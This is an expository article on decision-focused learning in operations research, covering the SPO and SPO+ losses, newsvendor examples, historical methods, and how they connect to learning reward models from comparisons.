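# Decision-focused learning and what it offers for learning rewards

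## How can a better forecast lead to a worse decision?

Decision-focused learning is a way of training predictive models whose output goes into an optimization problem. For example, a delivery firm might forecast travel times and then compute the quickest route, or an investor might forecast returns and then compute a portfolio. Practitioners usually fit the model for accuracy and leave the optimization for afterwards. Decision-focused learning instead fits the model so that the decisions computed from its forecasts turn out well, even if the forecasts become less accurate. The approach developed largely in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation. Its many other names include task-based learning, decision-aware learning, end-to-end learning and "predict+optimize" (Liu, 2026, *Decision-Focused Learning*). Artificial intelligence systems follow the same two steps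 when they learn a reward function, a numerical score for how good their behaviour is, and then search for behaviour that scores highly.

The case for the approach rests on a simple fact. Of two forecasts, the more accurate one can produce the worse decision.

### From features to a decision

The pipeline starts with features x, such as the weather and the time of day. A predictor turns them into ĉ, a forecast of the cost vector c, which lists the unknown cost of each thing the decision maker might do. A solver then returns w∗(ĉ), the decision w in the feasible set S with the lowest forecast cost ĉ·w. (The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) The decision maker carries out w∗(ĉ), which has a true cost of c·w∗(ĉ).

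Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure the damage from a bad forecast by

decision loss = c·w∗(ĉ) − c·w∗(c).

This is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of w∗(c), the best decision for someone who knew c. They call it the SPO loss, after their paper's title, and others call it regret. It is never negative, because no decision in S has a lower cost under c than w∗(c).

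*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to train the predictor. Two-stage training, or estimate-then-optimize, adjusts the predictor to reduce a measure of forecast error, such as the mean squared error, and uses the solver only after training. Decision-focused training puts the solver inside the training loop. The predictor makes a forecast, the solver turns it into a decision, and that decision is evaluated under the true costs to guide the next adjustment to the predictor.

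Suppose a driver must choose between two routes. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B actually takes 9, but the driver has only a forecast of its time. The solver picks whichever route looks faster.

| Forecast for B | Forecast error | Route chosen | True cost paid | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | B | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | B | 9 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 0.9 | B | 9 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 1.5 | A | 10 | 1 |
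| 20 | 11 | A | 10 | 1 |

A forecast of 10.5 is off by only 1.5, but it sends the driver down the wrong road, at a loss of 1. A forecast of 4 is off by 5 but causes no loss, because the driver still takes the right road. Any sensible measure of accuracy ranks 10.5 above 4, even though 4 leads to the better decision.

The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Liu proves that if a forecast misses c in some direction, missing by more in the same direction can never reduce the decision loss. For example, raising the forecast for B from 10.5 to 20 does not help the driver. A better forecast can lead to a worse decision only when the two forecasts err in different directions, one toward a change of decision and one away from it. Mandi and colleagues give a case in which the two errors are equal in size. Someone may take one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Forecasts of (1.5, 3) and (2.5,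 2) each have a squared error of 1, but the first leads the person to take the item worth 3, while the second leads them to take the item worth 2.5 and lose 0.5.

The same thing can happen with a whole fitted model. Elmachtoub and Grigas generate 20 observations of the costs of two roads, where each cost is a curved function of a single feature between 0 and 2, and fit one straight line per road. The lines from ordinary least squares follow the data closely, but they cross far from the point where the true costs cross, and the driver takes the wrong road for every feature value between the two crossings. The lines fitted to the decision loss look nothing like the data, but they cross in the right place, somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, and the driver takes the right road on all 20 observations. Straight lines cannot match curved costs everywhere (statisticians call such a model misspecified),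 and the least-squares lines are less accurate at the crossing in exchange for being more accurate elsewhere.

By design, the decision loss ignores that "elsewhere". This is also a reason for some caution about the example. Many pairs of lines do equally well on the decision loss, since they only have to cross in the right interval, and their forecasts would be useless to anyone who wanted to know how long the journey will take.

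### The geometry of a linear problem

Most of the theory concerns linear problems, in which the cost is ĉ·w and S is a bounded polyhedron, meaning a shape with flat faces and corners. A linear cost reaches its minimum at some corner, so each corner is the best choice for some set of cost vectors. These sets, called decision regions, divide up the space of possible forecasts. With two routes, the space is a plane whose axes are the forecasts for A and B. The diagonal, where the forecasts are equal, separates the region for A from the region for B. Liu notes that decisions restricted to whole numbers, such as whether to include a stop on a tour, also divide the space into regions, because there are still only finitely many candidates.

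Each region is a cone (a normal cone, in convex geometry), so it contains every positive multiple of every vector in it. Doubling all the forecasts therefore changes no decision. For example, (10, 4) and (20, 8) both select route B. The decision loss does not depend on the overall scale of ĉ, but scaling a single entry can change it. Doubling only B's forecast from 5.5 to 11 moves the vector across the diagonal. The scale of the true costs also matters, since doubling every true cost doubles the loss from a given mistake.

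Swapping the forecast and the truth can change this loss, though it never changes the squared error. If the forecast for B is 10.5 and B actually costs 9, the driver avoids B and takes a route that costs 10, which is a loss of 1. If the forecast is 9 and B actually costs 10.5, the driver takes B instead of the route that costs 10, which is a loss of 0.5.

The loss is constant within a region, where the decision stays the same, but it can jump at a boundary. As the forecast for B rises from 0, the driver's loss is 0 until the forecast reaches 10 and 1 from there on. This is a problem for training because neural networks learn by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the model's parameters move slightly. Here the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Mandi and colleagues trace the problem to the solver, which maps a continuous range of forecasts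 to a finite list of corners. More data does not solve this, because the average of many step functions over a training set is still a step function.

A special case also shows how hard the decision loss is to minimize. Elmachtoub and Grigas take S to be the interval from −1/2 to +1/2 and let the true cost be either −1 or +1. The decision loss is then 0 if the forecast has the right sign and 1 if it has the wrong one, so it counts errors in yes-or-no classification. Minimizing that count is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in many cases, so minimizing the decision loss in general is at least as hard. They propose minimizing a convex substitute, the SPO+ loss, instead.

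If the forecasts for the two routes are equal, the solver can return either one, and the loss depends on which it returns. If the loss counted whichever tied decision is actually best, a predictor could forecast zero for everything, making all the decisions in S tie, and get a loss of zero without learning anything. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume the worst of the tied decisions. Many later papers instead fix an arbitrary tie-breaking rule in advance, which makes no difference when only one decision is optimal under the forecast.

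The flat regions come from the corners of the feasible set S. If S is a disc, the best decision moves smoothly around the rim as the cost vector turns. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) shows that for such strongly convex sets, zero is the only cost vector with more than one best decision. The zero gradient arises in problems such as shortest paths, matching and scheduling, which are the kind operations researchers most often want to solve.

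### What accuracy does guarantee

None of this makes accuracy worthless. Forecast error puts a ceiling on the decision loss, and Liu gives a short proof. Write ŵ for the decision made from ĉ, and w for the best decision under c. Then

c·ŵ − c·w = (c − ĉ)·(ŵ − w) + ĉ·(ŵ − w).

The last term is zero or negative, because the solver chose ŵ as the cheapest decision under ĉ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the term before it is at most the length of c − ĉ times the length of ŵ − w. And ŵ − w can be no longer than the diameter of S, the greatest distance between any two feasible decisions. So

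decision loss ≤ diameter of S × ‖ĉ − c‖.

If "take A" is the point (1, 0) and "take B" is (0, 1), the two decisions lie √2, or about 1.41, apart. With the forecast of 4, the ceiling on the loss is 7.07 and the actual loss is 0. The better forecast, 10.5, lowers the ceiling to 2.12 but raises the actual loss to 1.

A perfect forecast guarantees a perfect decision because its ceiling on regret is zero. This is the justification for two-stage training, since a predictor whose errors shrink toward zero will eventually lead to good decisions, whatever the solver does with its output. But the forecast doesn't have to be perfect, because any forecast in the same decision region as c leads to an equally good decision.

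How much error can a forecast carry before it matters? El Balghiti and colleagues call a cost vector degenerate if it has more than one optimal decision, which for a polyhedron means that it lies on a boundary between regions. The distance to degeneracy of ĉ is the distance from ĉ to the nearest degenerate vector. If S is a polyhedron whose corners are known, and distance has its ordinary Euclidean meaning, there is an explicit formula:

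ν(ĉ) = the minimum, over all corners v other than w∗(ĉ), of ĉ·(v − w∗(ĉ)) / ‖v − w∗(ĉ)‖.

The numerator is the extra forecast cost of switching to corner v. The denominator converts this cost into a distance in the space of forecasts. The forecast (10, 10.5) selects A, and switching to B would add 0.5, so its distance to degeneracy is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. For (10, 4), the distance is 6/√2, or about 4.24, so the forecast would have to change much more before the decision changed.

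*Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a guarantee. Two cost vectors lead to the same decision if the distance between them is less than the larger of their two distances to degeneracy. The true vector (10, 9) is about 0.71 from the diagonal, so every forecast within that distance of it has a loss of zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A forecast of 9.9 for B is 0.9 from the truth, which is outside the guaranteed radius, but it still leads to the right route because the error is not perpendicular to the diagonal.

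A large distance to degeneracy shows that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. The forecast of 20 for route B is about 7.07 from the diagonal, further than any other forecast in the table, but it is on the wrong side.

### When the average is the right forecast

So far route B has had one true cost, but in practice the cost varies even when the features are the same, so the predictor has to account for a range of possible values. For a linear objective with known constraints, predicting the average is enough. The expected cost of a decision w is E[c·w | x], which equals E[c | x]·w because c enters linearly. Two situations with the same conditional mean E[c | x] therefore call for the same decision, even if one looks riskier than the other.

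Suppose that route B costs 4 on half of all days and 14 on the other half, with no way to tell in advance. The mean is 9, as before, so B is still the better choice on average, though A is better on half the days. A driver with hindsight would take B at 4 on the good days and A at 10 on the bad ones, for an average of 7, so even a driver with a perfect forecast of the mean has an expected decision loss of 2. A driver who believes a forecast of 10.5 always takes A and has an expected loss of 3. The gap between them is 1, the same as in the table. This follows from a general identity in Liu that the avoidable part of the expected loss equals the decision loss measured against the mean. The rest comes from not knowing the future, and no predictor working from the same features can remove it.

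The argument needs the cost to be linear in the unknown quantity, and the standard example of its failure is the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller must buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor*, write the expected cost of ordering z copies against a random demand y as

E[b·max(y − z, 0) + h·max(z − y, 0)],

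where b is the cost of each copy short and h the cost of each copy left over. Consider ordering one more copy. It saves b if demand turns out to exceed the order, and it wastes h if not. The two effects balance when the probability that demand is at or below the order equals b/(b + h). The best order is therefore a quantile of demand, and it equals the mean only by coincidence. If running short costs four times as much as having a copy left over, the seller should order enough to cover demand on 80 percent of days.

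*Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) uses this 80 percent ratio in a simulation where the best order is at most 25 + 3Φ⁻¹(0.8), or about 27.53. (Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.) If demand follows a bell curve with mean 25 and standard deviation 3, and b is 4 and h is 1, ordering 27.53 copies costs about 4.20 a day on average, while ordering the mean of 25 costs about 5.98. A seller who forecasts average demand perfectly, but gives it to the solver as though it were demand itself, therefore pays about 42 percent more than necessary.

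In this case a single number is still enough, if it is the right one. Yuan and Wang point out that if demand is a linear function of the features plus independent noise, the best order differs from the demand forecast only by a constant. They skip the forecast and learn the order directly from the features. But Liu describes counterexamples, due to Er and Liu, with several products at once, in which no point forecast of demand leads to the best order. The predictor then has to supply something closer to the full distribution.

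The mean can be an inadequate forecast when the uncertain quantity appears in a constraint, just as it can when the cost is curved. The newsvendor problem can be rewritten with linear costs by letting the seller also choose the number of copies sold, which cannot exceed stock or demand. This moves the unknown demand into the constraints, and the best order is still the same quantile of demand.

Knowing the mean is also not enough if the decision can wait until the uncertainty resolves. Suppose the driver first has to choose between a direct road that costs 8 and a road to the fork where routes A and B begin. A sign at the fork displays B's cost for the day. Plugging in B's mean cost gives the fork a cost of 9, so the direct road looks better. But a driver who reads the sign will take B only when it costs less than A, which brings the average cost down to 7. The fork is therefore the better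 choice, and a forecast of B's average cost can't show this.

### Rewards, policies and comparisons

The driver at the fork makes two choices in a row, and many AI systems make thousands. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The goal of both planning and reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward arriving t steps from now by γᵗ. Planning computes the policy from a known model, and reinforcement learning finds it by trial and error.

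For many tasks nobody can write down the reward function. It is hard to give a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate driving style. Developers then train a reward model, a learned function r that scores states, actions or whole outputs, and optimize a policy against it. The training data often consist of comparisons, in which a person looks at two outputs and says which is better. To connect comparisons with scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

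P(y is preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training chooses the r that makes the recorded preferences most probable, by minimizing the average of −log P(winner is preferred to loser).

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions. Doubling every score, however, turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2 and raises the predicted preference from 73 to 88 percent. The comparisons therefore contain information about scale, which does not affect the decision loss of a linear problem. Fitting a reward model this way is two-stage training, because the model is trained to predict which output people prefer, without taking into account the policy that will later optimize r.

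## Where did estimating for the decision begin?

Doubts about two-stage training are older than decision-focused learning. In inventory theory they go back at least to 1969, when, according to *Transfer Learning, Cross Learning and Co-Learning with Operational Data Analytics (ODA)* (Feng, Li and Shanthikumar, 2026), Hayes pointed out that a reasonable newsvendor order computed from limited sales data will be biased. Later papers turned similar doubts into methods for trading shares (1997), stocking goods (2005) and fitting regressions (2009).

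### A trading system trained on profit

Bengio's *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (1998, first appeared in 1997) describes a trading system with two parts. A neural network with parameters θ₁ scores each stock, and a trading rule with parameters θ₂ turns the scores into a portfolio. Separate training first adjusts θ₁ until the network's forecast error stops falling, then adjusts θ₂ until the financial result C stops improving. At that point the gradient of C with respect to θ₂ is zero, but the gradient with respect to θ₁ generally is not, so changing θ₁ could still raise profit on the training data. The exception is the unlikely case in which the most accurate network is also the most profitable.

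C is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, added up over the months:

C = Σₜ (log Rₜ + log Lₜ).

Rₜ is the growth from price changes and dividends, and Lₜ is the fraction of wealth left after trading costs, which Bengio sets at 1 percent of every purchase or sale of stock. Because of these costs, the best trade this month depends on what the portfolio already holds, so Bengio cannot optimize the months one at a time. He computes the gradient backwards through the whole sequence of months.

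The original trading rule, which drew on advice from financial specialists, used thresholds to label each stock good, neutral or bad, then sold some of the bad ones and bought good ones. A small change in a score usually changed no label, so the rule had the same zero-gradient problem as the driver's solver. Bengio replaced the labels with S-shaped curves that rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and trained the new rule's nine parameters together with the network by gradient ascent on C. There was some precedent for this in speech recognition. Bengio cites 1991 work by Driancourt, Bottou and Gallinari, who trained networks through a dynamic-programming step to get whole sequences of speech sounds right.

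The test used monthly data on 35 large Canadian companies from December 1984 to February 1995. Bengio used one network for all the stocks, with five input features and about three hidden units (the units between input and output). He trained it on earlier months, tested it on 18 later months, and did this four times to cover six years. Buying equal amounts of every stock and holding them returned 6.8 percent a year. The network trained on squared error returned 9.7 percent on average, and the one trained on C returned 14.2 percent. At those rates, 100 dollars would have grown to about 148, 174 and 222 dollars over the six years.

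Some of the gain in this comparison may come from a better-tuned trading rule rather than the new training criterion, because the squared-error network traded through the old rule, whose thresholds Bengio had set by judgment and a little trial and error. The result also covers a single stretch of one market's history, although Bengio averaged over ten random starting points for the network. A second experiment, with artificial returns, eases the concern about relying on one stretch of history. A network with ten hidden units generated the data, so the three-unit network could not match it exactly. Training on C raised the average margin over buy-and-hold from 4.6 to 6.9 percentage points.

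Bengio first became suspicious of squared error because profits sometimes fell during training while the forecasts were still improving. Lower error tended to go with higher returns, but networks with the same error could earn very different amounts.

### Ordering from a handful of sales

Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005), in *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, studied a newsvendor who must estimate demand from past sales. They proposed making the order quantity a function of the data, which they called an operational statistic, and choosing that function for its expected profit.

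Suppose each copy costs c and sells for s, and leftover copies are worthless. Suppose also that demand D follows an exponential distribution with mean θ, so that the probability of demand exceeding t is exp(−t/θ). An order of y copies then sells θ(1 − exp(−y/θ)) copies on average, and the expected profit is

sθ(1 − exp(−y/θ)) − cy.

If the seller knows θ, the best order is y = θ ln(s/c), the quantity at which the expected revenue from one more copy, s·exp(−y/θ), equals its cost c.

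A seller who has only n past demands, with average D̄, can put D̄ in place of θ and order D̄ ln(s/c). This plug-in order is the two-stage solution. Liyanage and Shanthikumar instead consider every order of the form αD̄ and look for the best multiplier α. The expected profit now has to average over the past demands the seller might have seen, as well as over future demand. For independent exponential demands, each observation contributes a factor of n/(n + α) to the average of exp(−αD̄/θ), which is therefore (n/(n + α))ⁿ. The expected profit becomes

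θ · [s(1 − (n/(n + α))ⁿ) − cα].

The unknown mean θ multiplies the whole expression, so the same α is best whatever the mean is. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives s(n/(n + α))ⁿ⁺¹ = c, and so

α = n[(s/c)^(1/(n+1)) − 1].

The table shows the results when the price is four times the cost. Profits are in units of c times mean demand.

| Observations n | Plug-in multiplier | Best multiplier | Plug-in profit | Best profit | Gain |
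|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.000 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 1.278 | 1.397 | 1.402 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 1.386 | 1.365 | 1.567 | 1.567 | 0.0002 |

With four observations, the gain is only about 0.4 percent. A seller who knew the mean, θ, would earn 1.614. Nearly all of the shortfall from that figure comes from not knowing θ, and a better multiplier can recover little of it. As n grows, the best multiplier approaches ln(s/c) and the gain shrinks toward zero.

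Ordering 1.278D̄ is the same as solving the original problem with a forecast of 0.92D̄ for the mean, so the seller does better with a forecast 8 percent below the unbiased sample average. When D̄ is too high, the seller orders too much, and a lower multiplier cuts these large orders the most. The correction can also raise the order. If the price is 20 times the cost, a missed sale costs 19 times as much as a leftover copy, and with four observations the best multiplier is 3.28, above the plug-in's 3.00.

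Rudin and Vahn (2014), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, note that the best multiplier can never do worse on average than the plug-in multiplier, because the plug-in multiplier is one of the candidates. They also point out that this guarantee requires the seller to know what family of distributions demand comes from. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, add that such small-sample gains depend on the problem's structure.

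A multiple of the sample mean is only one kind of rule. Three years later, Chu and colleagues (2008), in *Solving operational statistics via a Bayesian analysis*, showed how to find the best operational statistic, which had been an open question. For exponential demand, the best rule that ignores the sequence of the observations and scales with the data is a multiple of the sample mean, as Feng and colleagues report for the wider gamma family. They argue that any sensible rule should scale with the data, because the right order quantity cannot depend on whether the shop records its sales in items or in cartons.

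Feng and colleagues have since relaxed the assumption that the seller knows the distribution family. They found that average daily demand for one product varied widely across 60 distribution centres of the Chinese retailer JD.com, but the ratio of standard deviation to average was nearly the same at each. This suggests that demand at each centre is a rescaled version of a common random quantity. The seller can then use an old centre's long record to help set orders at a new centre with only a few days of sales. Their method uses the old data to simulate many small samples like the new centre's, and looks for the ordering rule that earns the most on them. As the old record grows, the result approaches what the seller could achieve if it knew the family.

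### A compromise between two regressions

Kao, Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Directed Regression*, studied decision makers whose regression lacks some of the relevant features. In their example, an advertiser can reach uₘ customers of class m at a cost of γₘuₘ², and each one brings in an uncertain revenue yₘ. With a forecast ŷₘ, the best choice is uₘ = ŷₘ/(2γₘ). Substituting this into the advertiser's loss and subtracting the loss of the best decision gives

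decision loss = Σₘ (ŷₘ − yₘ)² / (4γₘ).

The decision loss here is a weighted squared error. It has no jumps, and it puts more weight on customers who are cheap to reach, because the advertiser will buy more of them. If each class had its own regression, the weights would make no difference, because each would be fitted separately. Kao and colleagues instead use one set of coefficients for all classes, which reduces overfitting when data are scarce. When features are missing, improving the fit for one class can worsen it for another, and the weights determine which class takes priority.

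They compare ordinary least squares, which ignores the weights, with what they call empirical optimization, which minimizes the average decision loss on the training data. Directed regression mixes the two sets of coefficients:

r = (1 − λ)·r(least squares) + λ·r(empirical optimization).

Cross-validation picks the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest decision loss on data held back from the fitting. Kao and colleagues also prove that, in a model where the missing features are uncorrelated with the observed ones and little is known about the coefficients beforehand, the best coefficients are exactly such a mixture, with

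λ = 1 / (1 + σ_w² / (Nσ_ε²)).

N is the number of observations, σ_w the standard deviation of the noise, and σ_ε the standard deviation of the missing features' coefficients. If no features are missing, σ_ε is zero and the formula gives least squares. If σ_w is five times σ_ε, λ is 0.5 with 25 observations and 0.8 with 100. Missing features bias the least-squares coefficients away from the best ones for the decision. Empirical optimization avoids this bias, but its coefficients vary more from sample to sample, and reducing that variation takes more data.

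Their simulations follow the same pattern. Each problem had 15 quantities to predict and 60 relevant features, of which the regression used 50. With 20 observations, least squares and empirical optimization both had an excess loss about 20 percent larger than directed regression's, on average over 100 random problems. Least squares matched directed regression when there were fewer observations, and empirical optimization caught up when there were more. Least squares also matched it when the regression used all 60 features. The conditions were favourable because the simulated data came from linear equations much like those in the theory, and Kao and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

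Kao and colleagues ended their paper by proposing to extend the idea to reinforcement learning, where algorithms often fit a prediction of future rewards and then use it to choose actions. They regarded their own problem as the single-period version of this problem.

### Features, large models and gradients

Two papers from 2017, one by Donti, Amos and Kolter and the other by Elmachtoub and Grigas, combined this line of work with modern machine learning. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe directed regression as perhaps the closest earlier work to their own, but the decisions in directed regression have no constraints. A delivery route, for example, has to be a connected path, which a formula like ŷₘ/(2γₘ) cannot ensure.

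Operational statistics, in its original form, also had no clear way to use features such as the weather or the day of the week. In 2014, Rudin and Vahn added features to the newsvendor problem by making the order a linear function of them and choosing the coefficients that gave the lowest average cost on past data. They tested this on nurse staffing in the emergency room of a British hospital, where scheduling too few nurses means calling in expensive agency staff. The median cost on new data was up to 16 percent lower than with a two-stage method that assumed normally distributed demand. They also tried adding the sample average and similar summaries of past demand as features, in the spirit of Liyanage and Shanthikumar, but the best results with and without them were not significantly different. Elmachtoub and Grigas object that it is unclear how to use this approach with constraints, because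 a directly predicted decision may not be feasible. If the model predicts costs instead, the solver chooses a decision that satisfies the constraints.

The models had also grown. Liyanage and Shanthikumar chose a single multiplier, and Bengio's network had only about 20 weights, while deep networks can have millions and are usually trained by gradient descent. The earlier papers avoided the solver in ways that do not carry over to most problems. Bengio designed a smooth trading rule by hand for one task, and Kao and colleagues chose a problem whose best decision has a simple formula. The newer work looked for general methods that either differentiate through the solver, as Donti, Amos and Kolter did, or minimize a substitute such as Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss.

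Each group also had its own name for the approach. Donti, Amos and Kolter wrote of task-based learning, and Elmachtoub and Grigas of smart predict-then-optimize. Predict-and-optimize is another spelling of predict+optimize, and Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues prefer integrated-estimation-optimization. All these names refer to the same aim, and Liu counts operational statistics among them. But "predict-then-optimize" without the "smart" usually means the ordinary pipeline, in which the predictor may well be trained for accuracy alone. "End-to-end" is ambiguous too, since Liu also uses it for models that output a decision directly and need no solver after training.

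## What loss can stand in for the cost of a bad decision?

The decision loss of a linear problem is flat almost everywhere, so training has to use a substitute, called a surrogate loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived the best-known surrogate, the SPO+ loss, by replacing the decision loss with larger and larger quantities until they reached a convex one. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so following its slope downhill leads to its lowest value.

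### Three steps from the decision loss to SPO+

Write V(ĉ) for ĉ·w∗(ĉ), the lowest cost that any decision has under the forecast. Every decision w that is optimal under ĉ satisfies ĉ·w = V(ĉ). For these decisions, subtracting αĉ·w and adding αV(ĉ) changes nothing, whatever the number α is:

decision loss = max{(c − αĉ)·w : w optimal under ĉ} + αV(ĉ) − c·w∗(c).

The maximum is there because Elmachtoub and Grigas assume the worst of any tied decisions.

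The first step lets w range over all of S. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

decision loss ≤ max{(c − αĉ)·w : w in S} + αV(ĉ) − c·w∗(c).

Here α penalizes decisions that are not optimal under the forecast. As α grows, the right-hand side falls toward the decision loss, and for a polyhedron it equals that loss once α is large enough.

The second step sets α = 2. This can loosen the bound, but scaling up the forecasts can compensate, because α appears only as a multiplier of ĉ.

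The third step removes V(ĉ), which is a minimum of linear functions and therefore curves the wrong way for a convex loss. Its replacement is ĉ·w∗(c), the forecast cost of the truly best decision, which cannot be lower than V(ĉ). The result is

SPO+ loss = max{(c − 2ĉ)·w : w in S} + 2ĉ·w∗(c) − c·w∗(c).

No step lowered the value, so the SPO+ loss is never below the decision loss. It is convex in ĉ because the first term is a maximum of linear functions of ĉ, the second term is linear, and the third does not involve ĉ.

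In the two-route example, A takes 10 minutes, B actually takes 9, and only the forecast for B varies.

| Forecast for B | Decision loss | Bound after step 2 | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

The SPO+ loss here equals 1 minus twice B's forecast lead over A, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of 9.7 for B leads to the right route, but B is only 0.3 minutes ahead, so the loss is still 0.4. The loss reaches zero at 9.5, where the forecast lead is half the true lead of one minute. Unlike the decision loss, SPO+ depends on the overall scale of the forecast. Doubling (10, 9.7) to (20, 19.4) doubles B's lead and brings the loss to zero.

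When the decision loss counts classification errors and the true cost c is −1 or +1, the SPO+ loss equals max(0, 1 − 2cĉ). This is the hinge loss, the standard training loss for support vector machines, applied to twice the forecast ĉ. The hinge loss is positive when an answer is correct but its margin is too small, just as SPO+ is positive for the forecast of 9.7.

### One solver call per example

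The SPO+ loss has kinks, where the gradient is undefined. Convex functions have a substitute called a subgradient, the slope of a flat surface that touches the function at one point and never rises above it. One subgradient of the SPO+ loss with respect to ĉ is

2[w∗(c) − w∗(2ĉ − c)].

The vector 2ĉ − c equals ĉ + (ĉ − c), the forecast with its error added a second time. If the true best decision is still optimal under this exaggerated forecast, the subgradient is zero and the example doesn't change the predictor. For the forecast (10, 9.7), the exaggerated forecast is (10, 10.4), and the solver returns A. The subgradient is then 2[(0, 1) − (1, 0)] = (−2, 2), and a step against it raises the forecast for A and lowers the forecast for B.

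Training repeats four operations:

1. Take an example (x, c) and compute the forecast ĉ.
2. Call the solver on 2ĉ − c.
3. Subtract its answer from w∗(c) and double the difference.
4. Carry this subgradient back through the predictor with the chain rule, and adjust the parameters.

The decision w∗(c) does not depend on the predictor, so we only need to compute it once for each example. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) gives the same kind of loop for surrogate losses in general, with w∗(c) stored alongside each example. But the solver call in step 2 has to be repeated for every example on every pass, so 100 passes through 1,000 training examples require 100,000 calls.

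The loop uses only the solver's answers, so it also works for whole-number decisions. If S is a polyhedron with known constraints and the predictor is linear, Elmachtoub and Grigas instead rewrite the entire training problem as one large linear or quadratic program. Solving that program gives a very accurate solution on small and medium-sized problems, but the loop scales better to large datasets.

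### When minimizing SPO+ leads to the right decision

A surrogate is Fisher consistent if minimizing its expected value also minimizes the expected decision loss, for someone who knows the full distribution of the data and can choose any predictor at all. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this for SPO+ under four assumptions about the costs that go with any given features:

- The distribution of c is symmetric about its mean c̄, so an error of e is as likely as an error of −e.
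- The distribution is continuous, with a positive density at every cost vector.
- Only one decision is optimal under c̄.
- S contains more than one decision.

The forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ loss is then c̄, which for a linear problem leads to the best decision. The main step of the proof shows that the average subgradient is zero at ĉ = c̄. This holds when w∗(c) and w∗(2ĉ − c) are equal on average. If ĉ = c̄, then 2ĉ − c is the mirror image of c about the mean, and under symmetry it has the same distribution as c. Only α = 2 produces this mirror image, which explains the choice of that value. Continuity then rules out any other minimizer.

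Symmetry is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, because delays and prices often have a long tail on one side. Suppose that A always costs 10, while B costs 11 on 60 percent of days and 4 on the rest. B's mean cost is 8.2, so the driver should take B. But the expected SPO+ loss is 3.72 when the forecast for B is its mean, and reaches its minimum of 2.8 when the forecast is 10.5. With that forecast, the driver takes A every day. The outcome is the same if each of B's two costs is replaced with a narrow bell curve to make the distribution continuous. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a case with four corners in which the best forecast under SPO+ is zero for every cost, so all decisions tie.

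Symmetry alone is not enough either. If B costs 4 on half of all days and 14 on the other half, the distribution is symmetric about 9 but not continuous. The expected SPO+ loss is then 5 for every forecast of B between 7 and 12. That range includes the mean, but also 11, a forecast that leads to the wrong route.

The third assumption matters less. If both routes take the same time on average, forecasting the mean creates a tie, and the worst-case rule then scores the forecast as if it had picked the slower route every day. Any forecast that predicts one route is faster does better. A fixed tie-breaking rule removes the problem. The fourth assumption only excludes the case where there is nothing to decide.

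Squared error is also Fisher consistent, and it doesn't need the symmetry assumption that SPO+ does, because the mean always minimizes expected squared error. SPO+ should be consistent, but its consistency is not a reason to prefer it to squared error.

### How much data the guarantees need

A predictor trained on a finite dataset gets close to the lowest SPO+ loss without reaching it. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) works out how close it must get to keep the expected decision loss within ε of its own minimum, a relationship known as calibration. When the feasible set is a polyhedron and ε is small, the excess SPO+ loss has to be below a constant times ε². For a rounded set such as a ball or an ellipsoid, a constant times ε is enough, because the set has no corners. The decision therefore moves gradually with the forecast, and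 the decision loss grows only with the square of the distance it moves.

The excess SPO+ loss of a fitted predictor typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples. Combining the two results gives a bound on the excess decision loss that shrinks like n^(−1/4) for polyhedra and n^(−1/2) for rounded sets. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for polyhedra and 4 times as much for rounded sets. Liu and Grigas note that squared error already has a rate of n^(−1/2) for polyhedra, and they leave open whether SPO+ can match it.

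These results assume a well-specified model and need more than symmetry and continuity. For polyhedra, the density of the costs must be at least a fixed fraction of a bell curve's density everywhere. The 4-or-14 example shows why. If narrow bell curves replace the two costs, all four consistency assumptions can hold, but the expected SPO+ loss is almost flat between 7 and 12, so a predictor could come very close to the minimum and still select A. Liu and Grigas construct a similar case on a diamond-shaped feasible set.

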